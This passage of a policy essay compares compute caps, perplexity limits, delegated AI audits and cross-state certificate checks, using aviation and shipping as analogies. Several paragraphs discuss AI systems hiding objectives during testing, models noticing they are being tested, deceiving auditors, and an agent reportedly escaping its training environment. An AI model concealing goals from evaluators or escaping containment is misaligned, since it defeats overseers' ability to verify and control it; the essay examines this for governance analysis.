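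A numerical limit avoids several weaknesses of relying on a certifier's judgement. The draft's commentary cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as an example of a figure that prevents disputes over wording. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors needn't prove intent. And the limit applies before training starts, when the developer has no finished product waiting for approval, whereas airlines had already ordered the aircraft when the FAA reviewed MCAS.

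### Does AI lack aviation's feedback?

Aviation certifiers make mistakes, but those mistakes eventually show up in flight. The flight before Lion Air 610 was a near-miss, and the two crashes that followed gave investigators a physical failure to trace. That feedback came too late for the people on board, but it led to a grounding and a redesign.

A misaligned AI system might show no sign of misalignment before its release. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on AI. They argue that many now call for evidence of properties that tests of behaviour cannot establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Their main reason is that a system that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as one that never had it, so an inspector can't tell from the record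 which system was tested.

An inspector might then learn little from a pass. Suppose the inspector puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before testing. If systems with hidden objectives pass as often as systems without them, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If the tests expose half of the systems that have one and never fail a system that doesn't, a pass lowers the chance only to about 5%. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Anthropic models misbehaved less than an earlier one in a replayed test, but more often said that they were being tested.

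Still, AI developers do get some feedback. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. This was a near-miss, much like the flight before Lion Air 610. Scher and colleagues themselves rely on recorded misbehaviour as evidence that current methods don't produce aligned systems. They claim that the hardest problems will appear only in systems powerful enough that people could not recover from a failure. Nobody can test that prediction on today's models. The premise that feedback is missing is therefore well supported for hidden objectives, but weaker for the ordinary misbehaviour that developers already observe and correct.

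Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a bound on demographic bias, but they want inspectors to examine the inside of a model as well. They cite an experiment that used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. If a test of whole systems ever worked that well, a pass would lower the inspector's 10% to below 1%. But the experiment concerned individual answers, and outside inspectors don't normally get the access that probes require. Seth and Sankarapu also think the science of reading models' internals is still too immature to settle the matter by itself.

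Their paper also lists a bound on a system's catastrophic capabilities among the claims that behavioural tests can't verify. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. A treaty that capped capability as measured by tests would therefore have the same problem as an alignment certificate. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but they count operations instead because nobody can confidently predict before training what a system will be able to do.

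The premise about pressure also has some support. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient", in which developers' hurry to release products, governments' wish to compete and the convenience of simple tests all favour shallow checks. California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have required a safety determination by a third party. Its replacement, SB-53, still addressed catastrophic risk but relied on disclosure and incident reports. Seth and Sankarapu treat the gradient as a reason to expect weak checks to persist, but say they have not proved it is the cause.

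### Who would control the cap

A cap still needs people to set it, measure compliance and revise it. Under the draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, has final authority. It adopts the budget, which its members fund, and appoints the director-general of a technical body that runs the system day to day. The council's own initiatives need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

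| Decision | Who makes it | Result if the US or China objects |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both countries | The run can't start |
| Exempt a run above 10²⁴ | The technical body | No exemption |
| Raise the cap | The technical body | The cap stays where it is |
| Lower the cap permanently | The technical body | The cap stays where it is |
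| Lower the cap in an emergency | The director-general, at once | The old cap returns after 30 days |

The veto makes refusal more likely for individual projects. A developer that wanted to train an exceptionally large system would need both governments to accept it, and each has reason to distrust the other's companies. Raising the cap would be difficult for the same reason.

Once the cap needs tightening, however, the veto favours a weaker limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability have fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations after four years what would have taken 81 times as many at the start. To hold capability steady, the technical body would have to cut the cap to about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level at which monitoring begins. Either government could block the cut, and would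 be tempted to if its companies were gaining from the delay. The cap would then weaken without anyone changing it, whereas at Alaska Airlines somebody had to approve each longer greasing interval.

Scher and colleagues foresaw this and would restrict research into better training methods too, with good reason, since progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. But a research ban requires the sort of judgement the cap was supposed to avoid. The technical body would have to define research that leads towards superintelligence and keep a list of approved training techniques, and inspectors would have to decide whether a developer's code used anything else. The draft would also let the technical body pause a run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities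 or behaviors" until it thought the run safe to continue, so mid-sized systems would still need something very like a safety certificate.

Exemptions also reintroduce judgement above the cap. The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the director-general considers safe, and an exemption can permit training beyond 10²⁴ operations. Companies would have an incentive to describe a general system as a medical one. The veto offers some protection, but only while the two governments disagree. If both wanted exemptions for their own companies, each could choose not to veto the other's, and no other country would have a vote.

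### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI put forward perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a different proxy for capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own perplexity scores and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

In pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have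 lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), these limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their plan uses a cap to decide when a developer needs a safety finding, so somebody would still have to judge the safeguards.

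A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute cap because it would catch progress that the cap misses. When a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, perplexity can fall while the number of operations stays the same. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

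Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The measure covers only pretraining and leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

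Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may prefer a measure that suits it better, but OpenAI's models also support Kaplan's claim. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved a great deal. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that improvement.

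Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the gap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as it did for the leading ones. If the same holds for the most advanced private models, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since a cap would give companies more reason to improve everything else.

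Developers could also manipulate the score. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity varies with the test text and with how a model divides text into tokens, which makes scores hard to compare across companies. Under a cap, a developer would want its model to look weak, and if it could choose the test text, it could pick material that the model predicts badly. An inspector would need to choose the text, keep it secret and correct for differences between models. The inspector would also depend on the developer for access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

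Counting operations deals with part of Kaplan's objection, because Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training. But it doesn't cover the extra computing a finished model can use to answer a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws that assumed larger pretraining runs led to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to methods such as this extra computing. OpenAI's scores suggest that the warning was apt at the time, but also that pretraining has improved sharply again since GPT-5.3. Treaty drafters can't know which method will matter most a few years after signing.

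### How a cap can be captured

Companies and governments could influence a cap when drafters choose what to measure. AI companies hold most of the data on how perplexity relates to capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves what to publish. A treaty body using those figures would depend on the companies for information, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

The choice of number is just as vulnerable, because nobody knows which number is safe. Scher and colleagues call their own thresholds guesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A company that wanted a higher cap could therefore present it as a reasonable reading of uncertain evidence, and might believe this.

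A strict cap can serve an industry too. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft would let people keep using them but forbid anyone to train a new one on that scale. That would protect the models' owners from new rivals, the kind of benefit Stigler thought industries sought from regulation. The protection would be incomplete, since many developers have released their models for anyone to download.

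A change to a cap is, however, easier to see than a lenient safety assessment. Outsiders couldn't know that Boeing's representatives had left the ten-second test result out of what they told the FAA, but anyone can notice that a treaty limit has gone from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Better training methods are harder to notice because they weaken a fixed limit without changing the published figure. Scher and colleagues also concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry, and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

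The cap would not permanently remove the need for an alignment finding either. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Somebody would have to decide whether those conditions had been met, and the companies and governments waiting to build more powerful systems would have strong reasons to press for approval.

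## The case that delegated certification can be made to work

Supporters of delegated certification would rather build a body that can judge alignment than postpone that judgement with a cap. They argue that delegation failed at Boeing because of faults that treaty drafters can avoid, and that it has worked well elsewhere, including in most of aviation.

### Aviation's safety record

The FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying in the United States became much safer. In *Pillars of Safety*, a 2018 speech, Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, said US commercial aviation deaths had fallen 95% over twenty years. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FAA Aviation Certification* (2019), testimony to a House subcommittee six months after the second MAX crash, the agency said the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen 94% since 1997. It added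 that only one airline passenger had died in more than 90 million flights over ten years, and argued that this record showed its certification process worked.

The record is weaker evidence for certification than the FAA suggested. The figures cover flying in the United States, so they leave out both MAX crashes. Many other things improved in those years. Ambrosi, testifying for the Air Line Pilots Association, credited pilot training, shared safety data, maintenance, technology and oversight, among other factors.

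Airliners stay in service for decades, so most US flights in those twenty years used designs that the FAA had approved before it created the ODA programme in 2005. The record therefore supports the older form of delegation more than the one under which Boeing approved most of the MAX. It still shows that a country can delegate much of its certification and fly very safely. In January 2025 an army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people, according to AAAE's *Senate Aviation Subcommittee Hearing on DCA Safety Recommendations* (2026). This hardly changes the conclusion, because a mid-air collision is little evidence of how the FAA approves designs.

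### Expertise and the fair comparison

Supporters also argue that no public authority can know a product as well as its maker. The MAX case partly supports this. Boeing's engineers noticed the weakness in MCAS, but their concerns didn't reach the FAA.

The shortage of outside experts is severe in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate the most advanced AI employ only a few hundred people for that work. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK's institute had over 100 technical staff. Governments struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay, so a treaty that allowed only civil servants to examine AI systems might have very few examiners.

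A flawed certifier may also be much better than none. FAA engineers made Boeing redesign the 787's fuel-pump inlets, and the fault might have reached passengers without certification. Carpenter and Moss would call any capture of such a certifier weak, because the public is still better off than it would be with no certifier.

Comparing certification with no inspection is fair only if the certificate doesn't encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. For example, a government might allow the release of an AI system that it would have blocked without a certificate. Where states could agree on a cap, drafters also have to compare certification with the cap.

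### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed plan for a better certifier. Its authors come from 28 affiliations, including METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. They want outside auditors, commercial or non-profit, to check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information. An audit would cover the company's decisions, security and internal use of AI as well as the systems it sells.

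The plan grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. It calls the grades AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | One system for a few weeks, mostly by sending it queries, plus a few internal documents | Nearly everything the company states | Feasible already |
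| 2 (moderate) | Partial access to systems' internals for months, with safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't lying | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 (high) | Every model and decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

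Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they set dates for the top two levels. They guessed that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The level of audit might have affected whether an auditor found the result of Boeing's ten-second test. A level 1 auditor would have relied on Boeing's own account and probably missed the result. A level 2 auditor would have read internal safety documents and interviewed staff, and might have come across one of the documents that recorded it. A level 3 auditor could have demanded every such document. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors count it against a company if it withholds access without good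 reason, as financial auditors do.

The plan also deals with erosion. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed materially. Under such a rule, someone would have had to ask how far the 737 as a whole had changed since 1967. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this for AI, and that developers update their systems far more often than aircraft makers do.

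The scheme has a more serious limitation for certifying alignment, because its levels describe how confident an auditor can be that a company is telling the truth, and an honest company may not know whether its AI is aligned. Brundage and colleagues expect that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques could remain even at level 3. Their example of a level 4 finding is that a company has obeyed agreed restrictions on training a model for dangerous abilities. Such an audit would be at least as useful for enforcing a cap as for certifying alignment.

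They do plan for AI systems that try to deceive auditors, but in January 2026 they thought it would be "at least a few months" before any could do so in a very sophisticated way. Auditors can no longer count on having that time. They also describe level 4 as "treaty-grade", meaning that a state could rely on it even if it expected the other side to cheat at every opportunity. A treaty between rivals would therefore need level 4, which is the furthest from being ready.

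### An auditor of auditors

What Brundage and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX is that the FAA delegated to the wrong people. A company's own employees face pressure not to raise concerns, so they want auditors from outside. They add that a regulator without technical expertise of its own can become a "rubber stamp", and they take the government's difficulty in paying experts as a reason to prefer private auditors under public oversight. (They write that Boeing certified 96% of the MAX's parts, which isn't the same measure as the 87% of certification tasks in the inspector general's audit, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

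The argument for private auditors is the weakest part of the case that delegated certification can work. The FAA engineers who objected to the MAX's rudder-cable design had the necessary expertise, but their managers overruled them, and higher salaries would not have changed that. Private auditors also have their own history of failure, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it displeased Enron.

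They would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit, and limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15%, which may be unworkable with so few leading AI companies. They also want research into how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company they audit, a problem that has been studied experimentally in other industries.

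One proposal would place a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal and others like it. The body would set standards, subject to a government's final approval, and accredit auditors. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

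To limit capture by one government, the body would draw its money from several sources, and several governments would have the power to appoint and remove its board members. To limit capture by industry, a significant share of the board would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. These precautions are sensible, but much depends on details that Brundage and colleagues leave open. If any one government could remove a board member, each could threaten the board, but if removal required all of them to agree, a government could protect a member who served its interests. The accounting board's record is also mixed. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and paying too little attention to detail, which suggests that such a body finds weak audits more easily than it prevents them.

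### The conditional AI safety treaty

*Frontier AI Auditing* is mainly about companies and their auditors. The clearest proposal for a treaty that would act on what auditors find is the conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues put forward in 2025 after reviewing earlier plans. It is conditional because it would let developers build systems of any size as long as the risk stayed acceptable.

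An audit would become compulsory once the computing power used to train a model passed a threshold. National AI safety institutes, such as the UK's, would set and revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues don't choose a number, but the proposals they reviewed put the main threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. The treaty would cover both military and civilian systems, with no exemption for an international research laboratory, and it would need both the United States and China as members.

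Public and private auditors would divide the work. The institutes or other public bodies would test the models, because these tests involve the most sensitive information, and they would have at least partial access to the models' internals. The institutes would repeat their tests at intervals during development so they could object early. Accredited private firms could examine a company's security and risk management, where auditors in other industries already have established methods.

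Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about who could halt development. In their summary, the network of institutes has the authority to pause it. Under the detailed terms, the institutes judge the risk, but the member states are responsible for making the developer stop. An institute can therefore refuse to approve a system but still depend on its own government to stop the developer. Other countries might have to rely on that institute's assessment, since an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction.

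The terms also leave a gap when the evidence is uncertain. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states have to halt development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If an institute can't tell whether the risk is acceptable, the developer hasn't met its burden, but states don't have to halt development. Given the state of alignment testing, that could be the usual result. Drafters could close the gap by requiring development to stop unless the institute approves it.

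### Regulatory markets and Connecticut's pilot

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would delegate more. In their 2023 proposal for regulatory markets, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among the regulators to produce better methods than a legislature could write into law.

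Competition could also reward leniency, because a company would prefer the regulator least likely to refuse it. The government would guard against this by measuring outcomes and withdrawing the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly. That could work for harms that occur often enough to measure, such as fraud or faulty medical advice. It offers little protection against a rare catastrophe, since a lax regulator and a strict one would have the same clean record until one happened.

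Connecticut's legislature has approved a similar pilot programme on a small scale. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run it from October 2027 to March 2031 with at most five "independent verification organizations". These will check AI models against standards for preventing injury, property damage, loss of privacy and other harms. The act replaces an earlier 2026 version, which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes as a test of compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.

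Each organisation that applies to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements and targets it will use, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. An applicant that wanted clients would have a reason to propose targets that developers could easily meet. Verifiers must have a policy on conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't specify who will pay them.

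The act contains some useful safeguards. A verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, for example to its training data or intended use. The department can remove a verifier if a model it approved causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and a serious flaw in the verifier's methods was the cause. A developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage, unless it misled the verifier or acted recklessly. It cannot use verification as a defence in a case brought by the state's attorney general.

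However, the pilot will be a limited test of whether certifiers can refuse applicants. The act doesn't require any developer to take part, and a developer that fails can still release its model. The department must evaluate the programme by the end of 2028, at most 15 months after it begins, which is too soon to learn much about rare harms. The evaluators could learn more by counting how often each verifier refuses an applicant and checking whether refused developers then go to another verifier.

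Other American legislators are considering the same approach. California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification, in August 2026, according to Fathom (2026), the campaign group that sponsored it.

### Would governments enforce the findings?

All these designs depend on a government that is willing to act on a bad report. After the first MAX crash, the FAA's analysts warned that more could follow, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. A treaty could give a safety institute excellent information and still fail in the same way.

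Supporters answer that some of the pressure can come from insurers, customers and investors. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to want audits before they cover AI companies, and propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy for uses such as health and defence. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that customers can't currently tell careful developers from careless ones, so careful developers earn nothing extra. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A trusted certificate would help such investors assess those risks.

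This could spread auditing among companies that need customers and insurance. Brundage and colleagues admit that it won't reach every developer, because some sell very little to businesses, and that product testing has often covered every manufacturer only once the law required it. It also wouldn't restrain a government that wanted a powerful AI system for its own military.

Supporters can also rightly reply that a cap needs enforcement just as much as certification does. But a government would find a breach of a cap harder to excuse, because it can't easily claim that the evidence is unclear when a developer has used ten times the permitted computing power. If an institute reports that a system may be misaligned, the government can ask for more tests while development continues.

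Scholefield and colleagues accept that political will is lacking and that people may respond only after concrete harm. They would require companies to report incidents, so that smaller failures build support for enforcement before a larger one occurs. Aviation became safer in a similar way, and the approach could work for AI if warnings precede serious failures. It would not help if the first serious failure were irreversible, which is what supporters of a cap fear.

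Publicity might make it harder for governments to ignore a bad report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public register listing each company's auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions. But a government could classify the report on a system it considered vital to national security, and other states would then have only its assurance that the system was safe. Some proposals would therefore certify whole countries as well as the companies within them.

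## The case for having states check one another's certificates

A certifier that answers only to its own government can do little to reassure people in other countries, because that government may want the system approved. Some proposals would therefore let other states reject its certificates. A foreign regulator doesn't get its budget from the developer's government, and its own citizens are at risk if it accepts a bad approval.

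### Certifying countries instead of companies

The international body proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify countries' regulation of civilian AI. To pass, a country might have to license every model that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, every company that trains models on a large scale, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

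If a country failed, members would refuse to import its goods that depend on AI, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips. In a stricter version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before it could pass. Governments are often reluctant to punish a treaty partner and would rather leave it to others, but if the bans were already law, a government would have to act to avoid enforcing them.

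Trager and colleagues based the plan on three existing bodies. All three depend on member states to impose the serious penalties.

| Body | What it examines | What it can do itself | What states can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well each state oversees aviation | Publish the results and demand information | Ban the country's airlines |
| International Maritime Organization | Whether each state follows its shipping standards | Audit and make recommendations | Turn away, detain or delay the country's ships |
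| Financial Action Task Force | Whether each state's measures against money laundering work in practice | Put the country on a "grey" or "black" list | Restrict financial dealings with it |

The aviation audits began after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York in January 1990, killing 73 people. Almond recounts that Congress then questioned how well foreign governments supervised their airlines, and in 1992 the FAA announced that it would audit those governments. If a country fails, the United States can bar its airlines, and regulators elsewhere take notice. ICAO later modeled its own audits on the FAA's, and the European Union uses information from both when deciding which airlines to ban.

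Audits like ICAO's can miss a failure inside a system that looks sound. In 2019 the United States scored nearly 97% for airworthiness, the category that includes aircraft certification, against a global average of 79%. By then the FAA had certified the 737 MAX without understanding MCAS. States therefore also need a way to check individual products.

### How foreign regulators accepted the MAX

In aviation, states check one another's certificates through validation, in which one country's authority reviews and accepts a type certificate issued by another. Few countries have enough engineers to repeat all the original work, and even the largest regulators had stopped doing so. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) normally accepted each other's assessments without further investigation, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings*.

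EASA certifies Airbus's aircraft, so it had the expertise to examine the 737 Max more closely. But it worked under a 2011 agreement between the European Union and the United States. Its director, Patrick Ky, later said the agreement had led to less and less European involvement in projects the FAA had approved (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). That decline resembles the erosion inside the FAA.

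EASA's engineers concentrated on the features Boeing and the FAA had pointed out as new, such as the engines, cockpit displays and electronic control of the spoilers (panels on the wing). EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as new or critical. EASA validated the MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it.

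Canadian officials asked about MCAS. David Turnbull, Canada's director of aircraft certification, said that the system's full functionality "was not disclosed to us", according to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities' *Evidence* (2021). He blamed a breakdown in communication between Boeing and the FAA, which then affected Canada's review.

Neither authority had an obvious reason to favour Boeing, yet both accepted the MAX. Their independence didn't help, because they relied on Boeing and the FAA for what they knew about MCAS. A state that checks another's certificate therefore needs both its own evidence and interests separate from those of the manufacturer and the certifying state.

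### The groundings of March 2019

Foreign regulators also followed the FAA after the first crash. When it issued its emergency directive in November 2018, EASA endorsed and published the directive the same day, and the aircraft kept flying in Europe.

Regulators acted differently after the second crash, on 10 March 2019. The next day, the FAA told foreign authorities that it was reviewing Boeing's planned changes to MCAS, while China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX immediately. EASA suspended flights on 12 March because the evidence suggested the two crashes had similar causes. Its order also covered foreign airlines flying to or from the European Union. Some aircraft already on their way to Britain had to turn back. Canada and the United States imposed their own bans on 13 March.

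Almond interprets the groundings as a sign of doubt about whether the American system was impartial, and notes that the countries that acted early included both China, a competitor, and Britain, a close ally. Each country could close its airspace without getting the FAA's permission or proving that the type certificate was wrong.

China grounded the MAX only two days before the United States did. The foreign bans may have made it harder for the FAA to keep the aircraft flying, but they came after both crashes. The freedom to reject another state's certificate led to a faster grounding, but no state used it to refuse the MAX before it entered service.

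### What Europe and Canada then checked for themselves

Ky expected other authorities to want a second opinion on the FAA's work, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). EASA had told the FAA on 1 April 2019 what it intended to review. EASA's conditions for letting the 737 Max return included a broader, independent design review and no delegation of the decision, according to City A.M.'s *Europe ‘will not accept’ FAA’s safety decision on grounded jet*. About 20 EASA experts worked on the review over about 20 months.

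EASA's reviewers examined the whole flight-control system and the functions connected to it, and flew many of the tests themselves. In the simulator, some equipment failures had different effects from those recorded in Boeing's documents. EASA didn't consider the differences unsafe, but it could not have found them by reading the documents. The review also identified a risk that damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabilizer without a command. The original certification should have eliminated this risk, and Boeing had to separate the wiring.

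EASA also changed some of the aircraft's operating limits. Boeing had calculated the minimum height for using the autopilot by assuming that pilots would recognise a fault in half a second, and EASA allowed them a full second. It prohibited a type of approach that requires very precise navigation, because simulator tests with faulty sensors had not shown that the MAX could fly it safely enough. Boeing agreed to develop more reliable angle-of-attack data for a later version, the 737-10, and then fit the improvement to aircraft already in service. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS were "not an isolated case".

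Canada spent about 16,000 hours on its review, or roughly nine years' work for one person. Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return* (2021) lists what Canada required beyond the FAA's conditions. Pilots could switch off the stick shaker, a loud stall warning, when a faulty sensor had set it off, and they would receive extra training. Transport Canada added that these requirements did not imply that the FAA-approved version of the aircraft was inherently unsafe.

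These reviews show that a second authority can find real problems when it has test facilities, staff and time. But they were expensive, and the circumstances were exceptional. Boeing could not sell the aircraft in Europe until EASA was satisfied, and two crashes had made it politically easy for EASA to withhold approval. EASA approved the MAX ten weeks after the FAA did. Ky said the agency would scrutinise American designs more closely, and Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same* reports his warning that this would delay certification. The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets* reports that the closer scrutiny would also apply to Canadian and Brazilian aircraft.

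### Ports as a check on flags

Shipping safety has long depended on states checking one another's certificates instead of trusting them. An owner registers a merchant ship in a country, known as its flag state, which is responsible for the ship's safety. Owners can often choose a country that the ship never visits, and some countries run their registers as a business. Many flag states delegate inspection and certification to classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules for ships. The shipowner chooses and pays the society.

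Two oil spills showed that coastal states bear risk from ships they did not certify. The tanker *Erika*, registered in Malta and inspected by the Italian society RINA, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The *Prestige*, registered in the Bahamas and inspected by the American Bureau of Shipping, sank off north-western Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes. Both tankers were about 25 years old and had valid certificates. France and Spain suffered much of the damage.

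Port state control gives such countries some protection. A port's inspectors can board a foreign ship, inspect it and detain it until the owner repairs any defects. PortEconomics' *Port State Control inspections in the EU* explains that a series of accidents in the late twentieth century led governments to coordinate these inspections through regional agreements, starting with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. By 2012 its members were 26 European countries and Canada. *Flag and Class* (Laursen, 2012) reports that they sort flags into white, grey and black lists by their ships' inspection results, and that in 2012 they added a list for classification societies. Inspectors use a ship's flag and society to help decide whether to board it, so a certificate from a lax issuer can delay the ship.

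Owners seem to repair ships after an inspection. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied Swedish records from 1996 to 2001, including 874 repeat inspections, and found that ships had 63% fewer reported deficiencies at the next inspection. Part of that fall may be chance, because a ship that inspectors happen to see at its worst will usually look better the next time. A ship with fewer reported deficiencies also isn't necessarily less likely to sink.

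The evidence on accidents is more mixed. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) found a measurable effect of inspections on very serious accidents but not on lesser ones. *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) used more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 to estimate how far inspections reduced the risk of losing a ship completely. It put the average saving from port inspections at $70,000 to $190,000, but the median at $20,000 to $45,000. The gap suggests that a minority of ships account for much of the benefit, and the savings were indeed higher for older and larger vessels.

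Some owners respond by switching to a different flag state or classification society instead of repairing the ship. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 vessels over six years and found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, especially if they had done so before. This pattern is consistent with owners avoiding inspectors but doesn't prove it, since owners can have other reasons for changing flag, such as a sale.

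Inspections could therefore have both prevented some of the worst accidents and driven some bad ships to other flags. A ship that changes flag is harder to single out, but it still has to enter a port, where an inspector can see its actual condition.

### Would rivals check each other's AI honestly?

The United States and China would have good reason to examine each other's AI systems closely. Each fears that the other will gain a dangerous technology, and neither would lose business by finding a fault in a foreign competitor's system. An ally might be more inclined to trust the other state's certificate, as Europe and Canada trusted the US certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX.

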